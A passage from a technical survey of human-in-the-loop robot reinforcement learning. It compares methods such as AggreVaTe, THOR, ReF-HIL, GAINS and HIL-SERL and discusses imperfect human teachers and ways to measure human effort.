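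A second round would correct this mistake. The improved policy picks B whenever it reaches that choice, so under its values going on is worth 1.0. Repeatedly estimating a policy's values and using them to improve the policy is called policy iteration. It can be slow when the teacher is poor. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) describes tasks with T steps and two actions per step in which the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no change to a single action would improve grows at least in proportion to 2ᵀ. This is true even if the learner knows exactly how well each policy it compares performs.

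### AggreVaTe: letting the teacher finish

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, introduced AggreVaTe, which measures the teacher's values by experiment. The learner acts until a randomly chosen moment, then tries an action, which may also be random. The teacher finishes the attempt, and the program records the total cost from the tried action onwards. (Ross and Bagnell minimise costs, which is equivalent to maximising rewards.) Each attempt gives one sample of the value of one action in one state.

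AggreVaTe fits a model to all the samples so far, and the next policy takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. The new policy then starts the next set of attempts, so the samples come from states the learner reaches.

Ross and Bagnell illustrate the benefit with a car on a road beside a cliff. An imitation method such as HG-DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally serious. It might even learn to drive off the cliff at once, because the teacher steers straight after that, which is easy to copy. AggreVaTe would heavily penalize going over the edge.

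If T is the number of steps, the guarantee for AggreVaTe after many rounds is

J_teacher − J_learner ≤ T × ε

Ross and Bagnell define ε as the average value per step that the learner's best available policy loses compared with the best action under the teacher's values. This ε is never negative, so their bound guarantees only that the learner will not be much worse than the teacher. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) instead compares the policy with the teacher's actual behaviour, so its ε is negative if some policy available to the learner is better than the teacher in the states visited during training. Over T = 50 steps with ε = −0.01, the bound guarantees that the learner beats the teacher by at least half a point in total.

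Measuring values this way takes a lot of the teacher's time. In a 100-step task, an imitation learner gets 100 examples per attempt if the teacher labels the correct action at every step, while AggreVaTe gets one. Ross and Bagnell suggest first learning a reasonable policy by imitation, then refining it with AggreVaTe.

An expert teacher's values can also mislead a less skilled learner. Suppose a narrow road between two cliffs is the fastest route for an expert driver, and a longer road is safe for everyone. The expert's values favour the narrow road because they are based on how the expert drives. A learner with less precise control follows those values onto the narrow road and eventually falls off. To avoid this, Ross and Bagnell also describe a reversed procedure in which the teacher acts first and the learner finishes, so the samples measure what the learner can achieve. Its guarantee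 is strong only if the teacher visits roughly the same states as a good policy for the learner would.

### Looking further ahead when the values are wrong

A learner rarely has its teacher's exact values, and a small error that reverses the order of two actions can lead to a large total cost if it occurs at every step. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, construct an example with two rows of states. Each step has a cost of 0 in the upper row and 1 in the lower row. In every state, the learner can move to either row. The best policy stays in the upper row, so the true future cost is 0 from an upper state and 1 from a lower one.

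Suppose the learner's estimates are 0.51 for upper states and 0.49 for lower ones. Both are wrong by 0.51, and the lower row appears to carry a slightly smaller penalty. A learner that looks only one step ahead therefore moves to the lower row every time. With γ = 0.99, its total penalty is 99, when it could have been zero.

A learner that looks two steps ahead avoids the trap. From an upper state, it compares plans by adding the real cost of the next state to the estimated cost of what follows. Moving down costs 0.99 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.49 = 1.47. Staying up for one step and then moving down appears to cost 0 + 0.98 × 0.49 = 0.48. The learner therefore stays up, and it does so again when it repeats the comparison in the next state.

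Their method, THOR, generalises this to k steps. It uses the estimated values as the potential in Ng and colleagues' shaping bonus, then looks for the policy that minimises the shaped cost over the next k steps instead of the whole task. With k = 1 this is AggreVaTe's rule, and with unlimited k it is ordinary reinforcement learning with a shaping bonus. If the estimates differ from the best policy's values by ε, the loss from looking one step ahead can be as large as a constant times

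εγ/(1 − γ)

while the loss from looking k steps ahead is at most a constant times

εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ)

With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε falls from 99 when the learner looks one step ahead to 9.5 for 10 steps, 1.5 for 50 and 0.6 for 100. Because ε measures the distance from the best policy's values, it includes the teacher's shortcomings as well as estimation errors. With a poor teacher, the learner must therefore look further ahead, which makes the learning problem harder.

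Sun and colleagues tested THOR on simulated control tasks. They trained an expert program, recorded its attempts, and estimated its values from the recordings by temporal-difference learning. The learner had no further access to the expert. On four tasks with continuous movements, the learner learned very little by looking one step ahead, because the recordings covered only a small part of the possible states. Good results required a k of 20% to 30% of the task's full length. Using the same estimates only as a shaping bonus, with no limit on k, still worked better than learning without them. Estimates of a teacher's values can thus speed up a learner that checks them against real rewards, even when they are too inaccurate to follow directly.

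### Getting values from people's actions

AggreVaTe and THOR need a cost or reward to turn the teacher's behaviour into values, but a person who takes the controls supplies only actions. Viano, Moulin and colleagues note in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) that without rewards, it is unclear how a learner could estimate the teacher's values directly.

To work around the problem, their algorithm, OVI, starts with a set of candidate value functions and assumes that the teacher's true one is among them. The learner asks the teacher for actions in the states it visits and looks for a policy that does at least nearly as well as the teacher under every candidate. Such a policy must also do so under the true values, even though the learner never finds out which candidate is correct.

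OVI guarantees that the learner will come close to its teacher, but not that it will do better. An action that looks like an improvement under one candidate may be a mistake under another, and without a reward the learner can't tell which it is. OVI's main advantage is that the learner needs to represent only the teacher's values, which can be simpler than the teacher's full behaviour. In simulation, OVI outperformed imitation by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the teacher's. Viano and colleagues proved that recordings alone cannot give the same guarantee without stronger assumptions.

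Brown and colleagues try to infer the missing reward. Their method, D-REX, clones a policy from demonstrations and adds more and more random noise to its actions. It assumes that noisier attempts are worse, fits a reward function that ranks the attempts in that order, and trains a new policy on this reward. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, the resulting policies could score well above the demonstrator. They also proved a condition under which the learner must beat the average demonstration:

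J_best − J_demonstrations > ε_visits + 2e/(1 − γ)

The term e is the largest error in the inferred reward in any state, and ε_visits measures how far the learner's pattern of visits to different kinds of states is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 points to the right side and an error of 0.1 adds 20. The demonstrator must fall short of the best policy by more than that. The better the demonstrator, the more accurate the inferred reward must be for the learner to improve on it.

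The job is much simpler when the recordings include the task reward. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) estimates the teacher's values by temporal-difference learning, using the teacher's actual next action in the target. The learner then takes the action with the highest estimated value. This is the one-round improvement from the proof, except that the values are estimated, and the estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from the recordings.

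A policy constraint reduces that danger. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) found that improving on the recorded behaviour just once, under a constraint, beat the published results of repeated improvement on a large part of D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated tasks. They argue that repeated improvement does poorly because each round has to estimate values for a policy that nobody has run, and then exploits the errors in those estimates.

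*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows that splitting the improvement into smaller steps may help. The first policy stays near the recorded actions, and each later policy stays near the one before it. With squared distances, two steps can reach policies that no single step from the recordings can. With a KL penalty and fixed values, splitting adds nothing, because two steps with a penalty weight of α give the same policy as one step with a weight of α/2.

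On nine simulated walking and running tasks, one step and four smaller steps scored about the same when the pull towards the recordings was strong. When the pull was moderately weak, four steps averaged 79.9 and the single step 41.9. About 29 points of that 38-point gap came from the more cautious first policy in the four-step chain, since the fourth policy scored only 9 points higher than the first. The first policy also supplied the actions for the critic's targets. Keeping the later policies near the first one, instead of re-centring each time, made little difference on average. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for caution in training the critic than for re-centring.

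### How ReF-HIL combines a value floor and an action region

Luo and colleagues built *ReF-HIL*, published in September 2026, to both constrain the policy and shape the value estimates on a real robot. A separate critic, trained on successful human experience, sets a lower bound on the robot's value estimates. The robot searches for improvements only within a learned region around human actions, but it is not penalized for differing from the person inside that region.

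Training starts with 20 successful demonstrations. During practice, a person can correct the robot briefly and hand back control, or take over and finish the task. The separate critic learns from the demonstrations and from the human-controlled part of each successful takeover. This leaves out the robot's mistakes before a rescue, so they get no credit for the person's success. The critic also learns from attempts that ended in a state the person marked as beyond recovery.

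A reference policy fitted to the successful human actions proposes an action, a_ref, in every state. Its training gives more weight to actions that turned out better than expected. The separate critic estimates the value of this action, written I(s). The robot's main critic then splits its own estimates into two parts:

Q(s,a) = B(s) + ΔA(s,a)

B(s) is the value of the reference action, and ΔA(s,a) is how much better or worse action a is. In states from successful human experience, training adds the loss

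max(I(s) − B(s), 0)²

Suppose the separate critic values the reference action at 0.6 and the main critic values it at 0.3. The loss pulls the main critic's estimate up towards 0.6. If the robot's experience later raises the estimate to 0.8, the loss is zero and the estimate stays at 0.8. The floor can speed up early learning without capping the values at the person's level. It can also do harm if I(s) is too high, because the loss only raises B(s).

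Takeovers change ΔA instead. For up to ten of the robot's own actions before each takeover, training adds the loss

max(c + ΔA(s,a), 0)

where c is the small cost of each step. With c = 0.05, this pushes the value of each such action down until it is on average 0.05 below that of the reference action. B(s) does not change, so criticism of the robot's action cannot lower the value of the person's.

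To define the region, another network learns a score H(s,a) that is high near recorded human actions. It places a bell-shaped bump of width σ around each action. An action is inside the region if

H(s,a) ≥ 0.9 × H(s,a_ref)

If people always took the same action in some state, the region would extend 0.46σ from that action in every direction. If their actions varied around it with a standard deviation of 3σ, the region would be about three times as wide. Like SiLRI's limit, the region gives the robot more freedom where people are inconsistent.

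Inside the region, the critic uses its learned values. Outside, it replaces them with

Q(s,a) = B(s) − (c + d²)

where d is the distance from the reference action. Every action outside therefore ranks below the reference action, and the actor gets a push back towards it. This works as a policy constraint, although it operates through the critic.

The region allows small refinements more readily than new strategies. Suppose A and B in the two-action example are two very different movements, with scores in proportion to the teacher's 90% and 10%. If the reference policy proposes A, the threshold is 0.81 and B is outside the region, however valuable it is. If the reference policy has learned to propose B from the better outcomes, the threshold falls to 0.09 and both actions are inside. The robot's ability to switch to a better strategy therefore depends on whether the reference policy has already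 found it.

### ReF-HIL on five robot tasks

Luo and colleagues compared *ReF-HIL* with three earlier methods on a robot arm. All four methods used the same demonstrations, starting positions and update schedule. The table shows how often the robot succeeded without human help after training, in 60 trials for each method on each task.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
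| Push T-shaped block | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrew bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fit gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and insert plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route two cable branches | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

*ReF-HIL* first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice, depending on the task. HIL-SERL often needs longer than that to learn a task, so its low scores mostly reflect slow learning. *ReF-HIL*'s lead was largest on plug insertion and cable routing, which each have two stages and a reward only at the end.

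On the T-shaped block, *ReF-HIL* was more reliable than HG-DAgger but not faster. The published averages count each failure as 150 steps, but HG-DAgger's successful attempts took about 54 steps and *ReF-HIL*'s took 69. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to extra pushes that correct the block's position.

They then removed value shaping and the action region in turn. Without value shaping, success on cable routing fell from 95.0% to 46.7%, and the average attempt length rose from 78 to 149 steps. Success fell on the other four tasks too. This version lacked both the floor and the lowering of values before takeovers, so the test does not separate their effects.

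Removing the region reduced success on four tasks, most on cable routing, where it fell by 18.3 percentage points. On the gear task, however, success rose from 95% to 100% and the average attempt shortened from 40 steps to 20. The rise in success is three trials out of 60 and could be luck, but halving the number of steps is a substantial improvement. Luo and colleagues suggest that the gear task needs only small adjustments, so the region saved little exploration and kept the robot close to inconsistent human corrections.

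The version without value shaping or the region still kept the reference policy. When training the critic, it used the higher-valued of the robot's next action and the reference action in the target. The tests therefore measure what the two components add to a system that already uses human data.

To see how value shaping helped, Luo and colleagues took one successful cable-routing attempt from late in training and compared the estimates of two critics, one trained with shaping and one without, against the reward that followed. After about five minutes of training, the average error was 0.136 with shaping and 0.648 without it. The critic without shaping gave reasonable values near the end of the task but far too little value to the early steps. With shaping, the floor had supplied estimates for those steps before the robot could finish the task by itself. The floor also made some of these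 estimates too high, but those errors shrank with practice.

That attempt took 57 steps, while the shortest of the 20 demonstrations took 61. The robot's successful attempts in the final trials averaged about 72 steps, so it did not usually beat the best demonstration. Luo and colleagues did not publish the average length of the demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the robot was faster than the person on average.

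### Adding imitation inside the region

In the most informative test of the two routes, Luo and colleagues trained a version that kept the action region but added an imitation penalty inside it, and compared it with the normal version on cable routing. The penalty was the squared distance from the reference action, with the same weight as the actor's usual objective.

| Policy | Success on cable routing | Steps under human control |
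|---|---|---|
| ReF-HIL after about 70 minutes | 90% | 0% |
| With an imitation penalty inside the region | 45% | 11.3% |
| Reference policy fitted to human data | 65% | – |

Both versions needed less and less help at first, but their success rates later diverged. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limited the policy once the critic had found better actions. The normal version also outperformed the fitted model of the person. It succeeded in 95.0% of the 60 final trials, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in those trials.

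The version with the penalty did worse than the reference policy it was imitating, though. A simple pull towards the reference action does not explain this, because a policy that copied the reference exactly should have succeeded about 65% of the time. The compromise between the critic's preferred action and the reference action may have been worse than either, or this training run may have gone badly. Each version was trained only once. The reference policy came from a separate run, and its score is based on 20 trials.

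In both the main comparisons and the component tests, Luo and colleagues divided each set of 60 trials into three batches and reported the variation between them. This shows how consistent one trained policy is, but not how much the result would change if they trained the robot again. The large gaps on cable routing are still good evidence that value shaping helped, but the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

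The imitation test also used only one fixed weight for the penalty. A smaller or fading weight might have helped *ReF-HIL* early in training without limiting it later. A fading weight did this in the Kickstarting experiment.

*Res-HIL* reports the opposite result for imitation. Its actor has a constant imitation term, and without it, success after 30 minutes on the easier peg task fell from 100% to 20%. With the term, the robot still outperformed its initial cloned policy on every task. But *Res-HIL* has no action region, so without the imitation term, little besides a mild penalty on large corrections guides the actor while the critic is still unreliable. The imitation term also applies only to recorded human actions in the states where people took them, whereas *ReF-HIL*'s added penalty pulled the robot towards a fitted model's prediction throughout the region.

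## Teachers who are wrong, late or inconsistent

Designers have mostly had to guess how people teach. RLIF's simulated experts react to single bad actions, PVP treats every human action as correct, and SiLRI assumes that people are consistent where they are competent. Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of real takeovers tests some of these guesses.

### What people do when they intervene

The eight people in that study had experience controlling robots remotely. They trained HIL-SERL learners and were in control for about 40,000 steps. The researchers judged both the people's corrections and the robot's actions by the value estimates of a reference policy trained by reinforcement learning.

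All eight people tended to step in when progress stalled. This may be partly because their instructions were to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

People's corrections were worse than their demonstrations. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a state n steps from the goal has a value of γⁿ, so a value can be converted into a number of steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action a as

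n(s,a) / n(s,a*)

where n is the number of steps to the goal after the action and a* is the reference policy's choice. The reference policy scores 1.00 by definition. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. The ratio exaggerates mistakes near the goal, where one wasted step can double it, but other measures also show poor corrections. In 83% of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal. Depending on the person, only 52% to 70% of corrections had a higher estimated value than the action they replaced.

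The trained learner also often preferred a different action from the person's. The learner and the person each succeeded in about 70% to 80% of attempts, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think they had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The reference values probably exaggerate the person's shortcomings here. They are calculated as if the reference policy acts next, so the first move towards a left-side grasp gets a low value if that policy grasps from the right. TS2C undervalues overtaking for the same reason.

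### A simulated person

The researchers' progress-based simulated teacher is more likely to take over once the value of the robot's state has fallen by more than 0.158 in nine steps. A fall that large suggests a clear setback rather than a pause. The teacher's corrections come from a partly trained policy that succeeds in 50% to 70% of attempts.

On held-out human data, the model identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on single bad actions and 8% for random takeovers at the human rate. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened, so it does not reliably predict exactly when a person will step in.

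Experimenters mainly need a simulated teacher to predict which learning method will work best with people. The progress model ranked the six methods in the same order as the results with real people (rank correlation 1.0). The older models produced different orders. The rule based on single actions favoured HG-DAgger, and random takeovers favoured HIL-SERL.

The human ranking came from only four people and two tasks, and swapping two neighbouring methods would have lowered the correlation to 0.94. Three of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL (the full method, one without imitation and one without its bonus). HIL-SERL and RLIF learned so little that their order may be due to chance.

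Unlike the progress model, the earlier model *MILE* (2025) accounts for how bad the outcome could be, how much effort it takes to intervene, and what the person expects the robot to do next. Someone may step in sooner if the robot is holding a glass jar than if it is holding something unbreakable, even if its progress is the same.

### Random mistakes and constant bias

Averaging a person's corrections tends to reduce random mistakes but not a constant bias. Suppose a person's steering corrections miss the best angle by a random amount, typically 0.1. The average of 100 corrections in the same state will typically be off by only 0.01. If the person always steers 0.1 too far to the left, the average will be off by 0.1 no matter how many corrections there are. A policy constraint centred on that average will have the same bias. SiLRI may even tighten its limit, because it treats consistent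 corrections as reliable.

Value labels behave similarly. Suppose a teacher labels the better of two actions +1 and the worse −1, but mixes them up 25% of the time. The labels average +0.5 and −0.5, so the gap is smaller but the order is still right. With 50% errors, both averages are zero. A teacher who always prefers the worse action reverses the order, and more labels reinforce the mistake. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) found that learning from judgements alone failed once half or more of them were wrong.

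Even random errors do harm when feedback is scarce. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) flipped a teacher's good and bad judgements at random while training a neural-network version of COACH. In a pole-balancing task, the learner could still succeed with 40% of the judgements wrong if feedback was unlimited, but it did worse when feedback was limited. More feedback helps because random errors average out. At a 40% error rate, the majority of 11 judgements about an action is right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

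One remedy trains a classifier on a small set of correct judgements, then uses it to discard or reverse the judgements that look most wrong. With this filter, learners coped with error rates of up to 40% in three simulated tasks. But the method requires a known error rate and assumes that every judgement is equally likely to be wrong. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that errors can be harder to detect when they depend on features of the behaviour. For example, a teacher who marks down every fast movement makes mistakes that look like a genuine preference.

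Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, tested both kinds of error on a method that combines value shaping with a task reward. The teacher reviews short recordings of the learner's behaviour and corrects one action in each. Training then reduces

max over all actions of [Q(s,a) + m(a)] − Q(s, teacher's action)

where m is 0 for the teacher's action and 0.05 for every other. The loss reaches zero once the teacher's action leads all the others by at least 0.05. Temporal-difference updates from the task reward train the same values.

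The teachers in the main tests were programs. In a driving simulation and two Atari games, the learner performed well when up to a quarter of the corrections were random, and it did much better than the teacher when half were random. It also outperformed its teacher in most of the Atari tests that used weaker programs as teachers. More corrections from these weaker teachers tended to make the learner worse, whereas more corrections with random errors made its results steadier and did not necessarily lower them. This is the most direct evidence that bias and random error affect value shaping differently.

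On the policy side, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the skill of a simulated teacher. HG-DAgger was competitive when the teacher always succeeded but fell behind as the teacher got worse. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teachers, which agrees with SiLRI's small comparison of a skilled and an unskilled operator.

A critic does not always protect a learner that also imitates from bad advice. When Bonetta and colleagues replaced their usual teacher with one that acted at random, the learner's score fell to 0 on a task that involves crossing a gap in a field of lava, while PPO without a teacher scored 0.945. In their main tests, they gave more weight to imitating actions that the critic rated as better than expected, but this brought no consistent benefit over plain imitation. Before the learner's first success, the critic has little basis for telling good advice from bad.

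Sometimes only part of a takeover is biased. Operators of humanoid robots often hesitate or pull back a hand while they adjust to the robot's pose. In *ROVE* (2026), a version of HG-DAgger copied this hesitation and did worse on both tasks than the policy it started from. *ROVE* instead subtracts 500 points at the end of the adjustment phase, which lowers the value of everything that led up to it. Its critic also gives extra weight to outcomes better than its estimate. If a state leads equally often to outcomes of 0.2 and 0.8, an ordinary critic learns 0.5, while one that gives nine times as much weight to underestimates learns 0.74. The robot can then favour actions that lead to better recoveries. Over three rounds of practice, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

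### Late takeovers

A teacher who steps in late shows the learner how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that leaves its path and is about to hit a tree. If the teacher takes over just before the crash, the robot may learn to avoid trees but not to stay on the path.

With the same amount of data from each teacher, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 at controlling a simulated humanoid when the teacher was prompt, 3,714 when the teacher was average and 3,343 when the teacher was slow. A policy constraint based on late corrections also lacks data from the states where the trouble begins, so in those states it can only hold the learner close to a guess about what the person would do.

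With value shaping, a teacher's delay makes it harder to identify which action was at fault. RLIF's penalty for a takeover can propagate back to the earlier action that made the takeover inevitable. But a late takeover may also interrupt a robot that has begun to recover, and the penalty then falls on a good action.

Blaming the actions in a fixed period before each takeover does not solve the problem of slow teachers. Zhu and colleagues tested EIL, an earlier method that labels actions shortly before a takeover as bad and actions well away from one as good. When the teacher is slow to react, EIL labels as good some mistakes that the teacher had not yet noticed.

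In their own method, LfDI, the person rates how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that the person could no longer prevent. LfDI then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover at level 3 should have a higher total cost than one that a supervisor at level 3 or below allowed to continue. A network learns a cost for each action from these comparisons, and from human actions with random noise added. The policy imitates human actions where they are available, and minimises the learned cost in every state. Like TAMER's predictions of approval, the cost covers only the current action and does not add up future effects.

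People supervised the training of cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how far the cars then drove without help and how often they crashed or left the road.

| Method | Distance | Runs that ended early |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| LfDI with less accurate delay ratings | 706 | 58% |

The highway cars had over 2,200 human interventions to learn from, more than in the other tests. At a simulated junction, LfDI completed the task about as often as HG-DAgger (51% against 52% of the time). Of LfDI's runs, 40% ended early, compared with 45% for HG-DAgger.

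### GAINS and inconsistent timing

People are also inconsistent in how late they respond. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second between viewings. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

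In GAINS, the robot gets 10 points for success and loses 1 for a safety violation or for the step just before a takeover. The same action in the same state may therefore bring a penalty on one attempt but not on another. An ordinary critic learns only the average return, whereas GAINS learns a distribution of returns, using two networks that each predict 25 quantiles (values spaced from the worst likely returns to the best). To calculate a target, it pools the 50 predictions for the next state and action, drops the two highest to counter overestimation, discounts the rest and adds the reward.

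Before each move, the robot samples several actions from its policy and carries out the one with the highest average over the lower quantiles. Suppose pushing a box quickly returns 8 points 60% of the time and −1 otherwise, while pushing it slowly always returns 4. The fast push has the higher overall average, 4.4, but it averages only 0.8 over the worst half of outcomes, so a robot that considers only that half chooses the slow push. The actor still trains to maximise the average over all the quantiles, so the caution applies only when the robot chooses among the sampled actions.

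In four simulated tasks, people decided when to intervene but trained programs supplied the corrections, so the experiment tested human timing but not the mistakes people make when correcting. GAINS succeeded in 94% of attempts at arranging boxes, 44 percentage points more than RLIF and 67 more than HIL-SERL. Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF the task reward as well. Without it, RLIF's performance in the cabinet task collapsed after about 3,000 steps because it learned mainly to avoid interventions. In two easier tasks, a method that imitates the more successful recorded actions did about as well as GAINS. After deliberate disturbances, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of attempts on average, 43 points more than HIL-SERL.

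On real robots, with people supplying the corrections too, GAINS took 35 to 60 minutes to reach over 90% success at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. It also completed the tasks in fewer steps than the human demonstrations.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from handling inconsistent timing. On the box task, choosing actions without the extra caution lowered success by 13.4 points, and a critic that learned only averages also did clearly worse. The largest reported drop, 30.7 points, came from lowering a threshold in the critic's loss from 10 to 1. GAINS squares errors up to this threshold and penalizes larger ones less steeply, so the higher setting lets a rare success change the values quickly. With the lower one, the critic learned more slowly from successes, which would be a problem even with a perfectly punctual teacher. Zhang and colleagues did not run a controlled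 test that varied how consistent the timing was. They had also used GAINS to train the programs that supplied corrections for the box and rope tasks, the two where it had its clearest lead.

### A teacher with another valid solution

A teacher can also mislead a learner by preferring a different solution that works equally well. Suppose a robot can grasp a part from the left, at −0.5, or from the right, at +0.5. If a person uses both sides equally, a Gaussian model of their actions has its mean at 0, which sends the gripper into the part. SiLRI's limit loosens because the actions vary widely, so the policy can follow the critic's estimates to one side. If the person always grasps from the left and the robot has learned to grasp from the right, the limit is tighter and may pull the robot away from a grasp that works.

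With value shaping, the effect of correcting a grasp that already works depends on how the method uses the correction. PVP labels the robot's grasp −1. PACT treats the critic's higher value for that grasp as an error, and lowers the values of earlier steps if it has flagged them as a bad segment. RLIF doesn't copy the person's grasp, so it does no harm as long as the person lets the robot continue. If the person interrupts because the robot's grasp looks unfamiliar, RLIF teaches the robot to avoid that grasp.

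The closest experiment is the Pac-Man test by Cederborg and colleagues, in which the learner did better with people's labels than with labels from a program that accepted only one winning strategy. The records that Teegavarapu and colleagues collected suggest that such disagreements are common in robotics, but the experiments did not compare equally skilled teachers who preferred different solutions. How much these disagreements harm each approach is therefore unknown.

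### When the values themselves are wrong

Value shaping relies on a critic whose estimates may be too high even if the teacher makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues observed real robots returning to bad states after repeated corrections. They attribute this partly to the actor, which favors actions with the highest estimates and so tends to choose ones the critic overrates. Human actions also differ from the policy's, and the critic updates many times for each new piece of data. PACT addresses a further cause, which is that a mistake gets credit when a person rescues the attempt. In *ROVE*, the critic overrated a partly erased whiteboard until its training included videos of people doing the task. A policy constraint limits how far the actor can follow such errors but does not correct them.

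A bonus for human actions can also spread to actions that should not receive it. Q-OIL's second critic stops the bonus from passing back to earlier steps, but Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that some of it can still reach the robot's own actions near a correction, because neural networks tend to give similar values to similar states and actions.

The task reward may be wrong too. Zhao and colleagues warn that a program that recognises success with 95% precision before training can still make many errors once the robot starts to explore. In SiLRI, a false success earns 10 points, and more practice cannot correct the value estimates if the program keeps making the same mistake. Operators therefore used a foot pedal to correct the program's labels during training, and the system retrained the program on the corrected labels.

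Corrections to actions can also make up for a poor reward. Jiang and colleagues tested several incomplete rewards in the driving simulation, including one that only penalized crashes. Reinforcement learning with these rewards alone was unstable, but with 1,500 corrections the learner soon drove about as well as its simulated teacher. In a small trial, people supplied 500 corrections and the reward again only penalized crashes. The car learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a policy that only copied the corrections. Jiang and colleagues expect that the teacher and the reward tend to be wrong in different states. The combination works only if this is true, because neither can correct the other where both favour the same bad action.

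The two signals also have to be on compatible scales. When Jiang and colleagues combined PVP's labels with the game's reward in Atari Boxing, the learner scored 13, while their own method scored 62 and the teacher 66. They blame PVP's fixed targets of +1 and −1, which cannot adapt to the size of the rewards. Their loss requires only that the teacher's action be valued above the others by a small margin. The Boxing result supports the idea that a mismatch in scale contributed to PVP's lower success in the driving simulators when Peng and colleagues added the task reward.

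## Human time and data: what each approach costs

The intervention rate leaves out some of the work people do during training, such as when SiLRI's operators corrected reward labels with a foot pedal. In an extreme case, Luo and colleagues, who designed HIL-SERL, trained a robot arm to whip one block out of a Jenga tower. Nobody took control during training because correcting a whip stroke halfway through is impractical, so the intervention rate was zero. But the robot took 10,000 steps over 500 attempts of 20 steps each, and a person marked the result and reset the tower after every attempt. Training lasted 75 minutes, an average of one attempt every nine seconds.

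### Units of human effort

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Every action by the robot or the person | Resets, pauses and computation |
| Robot time | Minutes of training | Often preparation, such as training on demonstrations |
| Human-controlled steps | Steps during takeovers | Watching, resetting and labelling |
| Intervention rate | The human-controlled share of steps | How long training lasts |
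| Demonstrations | Recordings made before training | All later help |
| Supervision time | Hours a person has to be present | How hard the person works |

Methods can rank differently depending on which of these units is used. Suppose one method trains for 60 minutes with the person in control 40% of the time, and another trains for 150 minutes with the person in control 10% of the time. The second needs less human control (15 minutes instead of 24), but it occupies the supervisor for an extra hour and a half.

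The measured improvement also depends on the unit. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, PACT cut average training time by 22% and the average intervention rate by 31% compared with HIL-SERL. Multiplying the intervention rate by the training time for each task gives a rough estimate of the minutes under human control, which fell by 41%. In the backpack task of Teegavarapu and colleagues, Q-OIL needed less than half as many takeovers as the version without its bonus (17 compared with 36), but the share of human-controlled steps fell only from 25.2% to 18.1% because Q-OIL's takeovers were longer on average.

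Researchers calculate the intervention rate in two ways. HIL-SERL averages the rates of individual episodes, while Liu and colleagues divide all human-controlled steps by all steps. If a person controls 100 steps of a 200-step episode and none of a 50-step episode, the first method gives 25% and the second gives 40%.

The human intervention rate in *UniIntervene++* counts only the steps a human controls, so it can fall when a program takes over some of the corrections. Supervision time may not fall, however, if a person still has to stand by for safety.

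When teachers give hints or judgements, their effort is usually measured in labels. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a network on hints such as "more to the left", then used it to adjust the learner's actions in every second episode. In a simulated navigation task, 350 to 500 hints were enough to guide the learner to the goal. Good-or-bad scores took almost ten times as many labels, but demonstrations took only 50 to 100. A demonstration label must give the correct action rather than just a direction, so it may take longer to give than a hint. Hints would save time overall only if it took at least 3.5 to 10 times as long. Programs supplied the labels in these comparisons, so the results don't show how long people would take.

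### HIL-SERL in its designers' hands

Luo and colleagues released HIL-SERL in 2024 and published it in *Science Robotics* in 2025. For most tasks, an operator first spends about five minutes collecting roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure to train the program that gives the reward. The operator then usually records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the robot chooses ten actions a second while the operator watches, ready to take over with a 3D mouse.

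Several design choices make the robot's own practice more efficient and safer. A vision network already trained on ordinary photographs processes the camera images. The robot tracks its hand's position relative to where the hand started, so a skill can still work when the target moves. For tasks that involve contact, the controller limits the force the arm can apply. The robot uses a separate critic to choose whether to open, close or hold the gripper.

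Luo and colleagues advise operators to give specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this makes the critic's estimates too high. PACT later tried to correct the same problem within the algorithm.

The table shows how much human time and data each task took. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on every task. "Imitation" is HG-DAgger, except on the last two tasks, where it is behaviour cloning.

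| Task | Training time | Steps | Imitation: success | Seconds per attempt: imitation | Seconds per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
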